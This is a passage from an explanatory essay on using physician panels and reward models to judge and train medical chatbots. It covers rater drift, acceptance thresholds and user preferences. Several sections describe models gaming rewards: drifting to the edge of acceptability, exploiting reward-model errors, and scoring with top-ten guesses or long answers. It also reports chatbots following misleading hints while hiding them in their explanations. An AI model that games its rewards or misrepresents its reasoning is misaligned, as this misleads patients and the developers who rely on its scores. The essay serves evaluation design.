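
A panel's verdicts may change because medical guidelines change, or because people expect more from newer models, as the Arena votes suggest. The developer also changes the instructions. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because it is still developing its definitions and methods.

Having a new panel rate some old replies again shows how much of a change in scores comes from the model and how much from the raters' standard. Suppose the first panel allows 80% of the old model's replies. A year later, a new panel allows 70% of the same replies and 85% of the new model's. The new panel is stricter, so the model has improved by 15 points, rather than the 5 points found by comparing 80% with 85%. Goldfarb and colleagues keep about 65% of their test prompts fixed and refresh the rest. A similar split would let the chest-pain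 researchers track changes without testing every model only on the same questions.

Replies that the panel once allowed may become unsafe, so a developer should also repeat the survey after a relevant change in medical guidance.

### Models that aim for the limit

If every acceptable reply earns the same reward, that reward does not favour reply 6 over a barely acceptable one. If the model is also rewarded for something else, such as keeping users talking, training may push it towards the edge of what the panel allows. The scores work against this by giving better replies within the acceptable set a higher reward.

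The edge of the acceptable range is also uncertain. Suppose a reply is acceptable if no more than 20% of physicians would flag it, and a reward model estimates that share with a standard error of 10 points. A reply with an estimated share of 19% has about a 46% chance of being over the limit. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer would have to accept only replies with an estimate of 3.5% or less. Even that margin may be too small after optimisation, which tends to select the replies whose share the reward model underestimates most. Pukdee and colleagues cite research in which choosing from too many samples made outputs worse for this reason.

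Lenient marking schemes are easier to game. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the first 50 tokens (about 40 words) of each of 50 hospital cases, which were typically about 1,600 tokens long. The correct diagnosis was among its top ten suggestions in 42% of cases, but came first in only 12%. A marking scheme that credits any of ten suggestions can therefore reward informed guessing. Long answers can earn points in a similar way, so HealthBench Professional penalises length.

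The best check is to show physicians new replies from the trained model. If the physicians flag far more of these replies than the reward model predicted, the trained model has learned to exploit the reward model's errors. The developer can add those replies to the training data and repeat the process.

### Experts' limits and users' wishes

A physician might flag reply 9 because an ambulance seems excessive, while a patient who lives alone would rather have one.

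In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public what they wanted from AI answers. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four responses to each prompt, rated possible criteria from −10 to +10 and could write their own. In a later test, the response that better met the criteria was the one individuals preferred in a little over 60% of comparisons, and the one the group ranked higher overall in about 75%. The criteria therefore predict the group's preferences better than any one user's. The shorter version of the dataset, which keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, favours the participants' dominant views.

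Users' approval can't replace the limits experts set either. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* tested three chatbots on medical exam questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The chatbots chose that answer 74–85% of the time, and two of them almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. A patient reading such an explanation would have little chance of noticing why the answer was wrong.

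A developer could use flags for factual errors and serious danger to rule out replies, and users' preferences to help choose among the rest. If physicians flag reply 9 only because they consider it excessive, and the reasons they give concern cost or convenience, the chatbot could still offer an ambulance to a patient who wants one. But sending an unnecessary ambulance may delay one for someone else, so some limits have to account for people outside the conversation.
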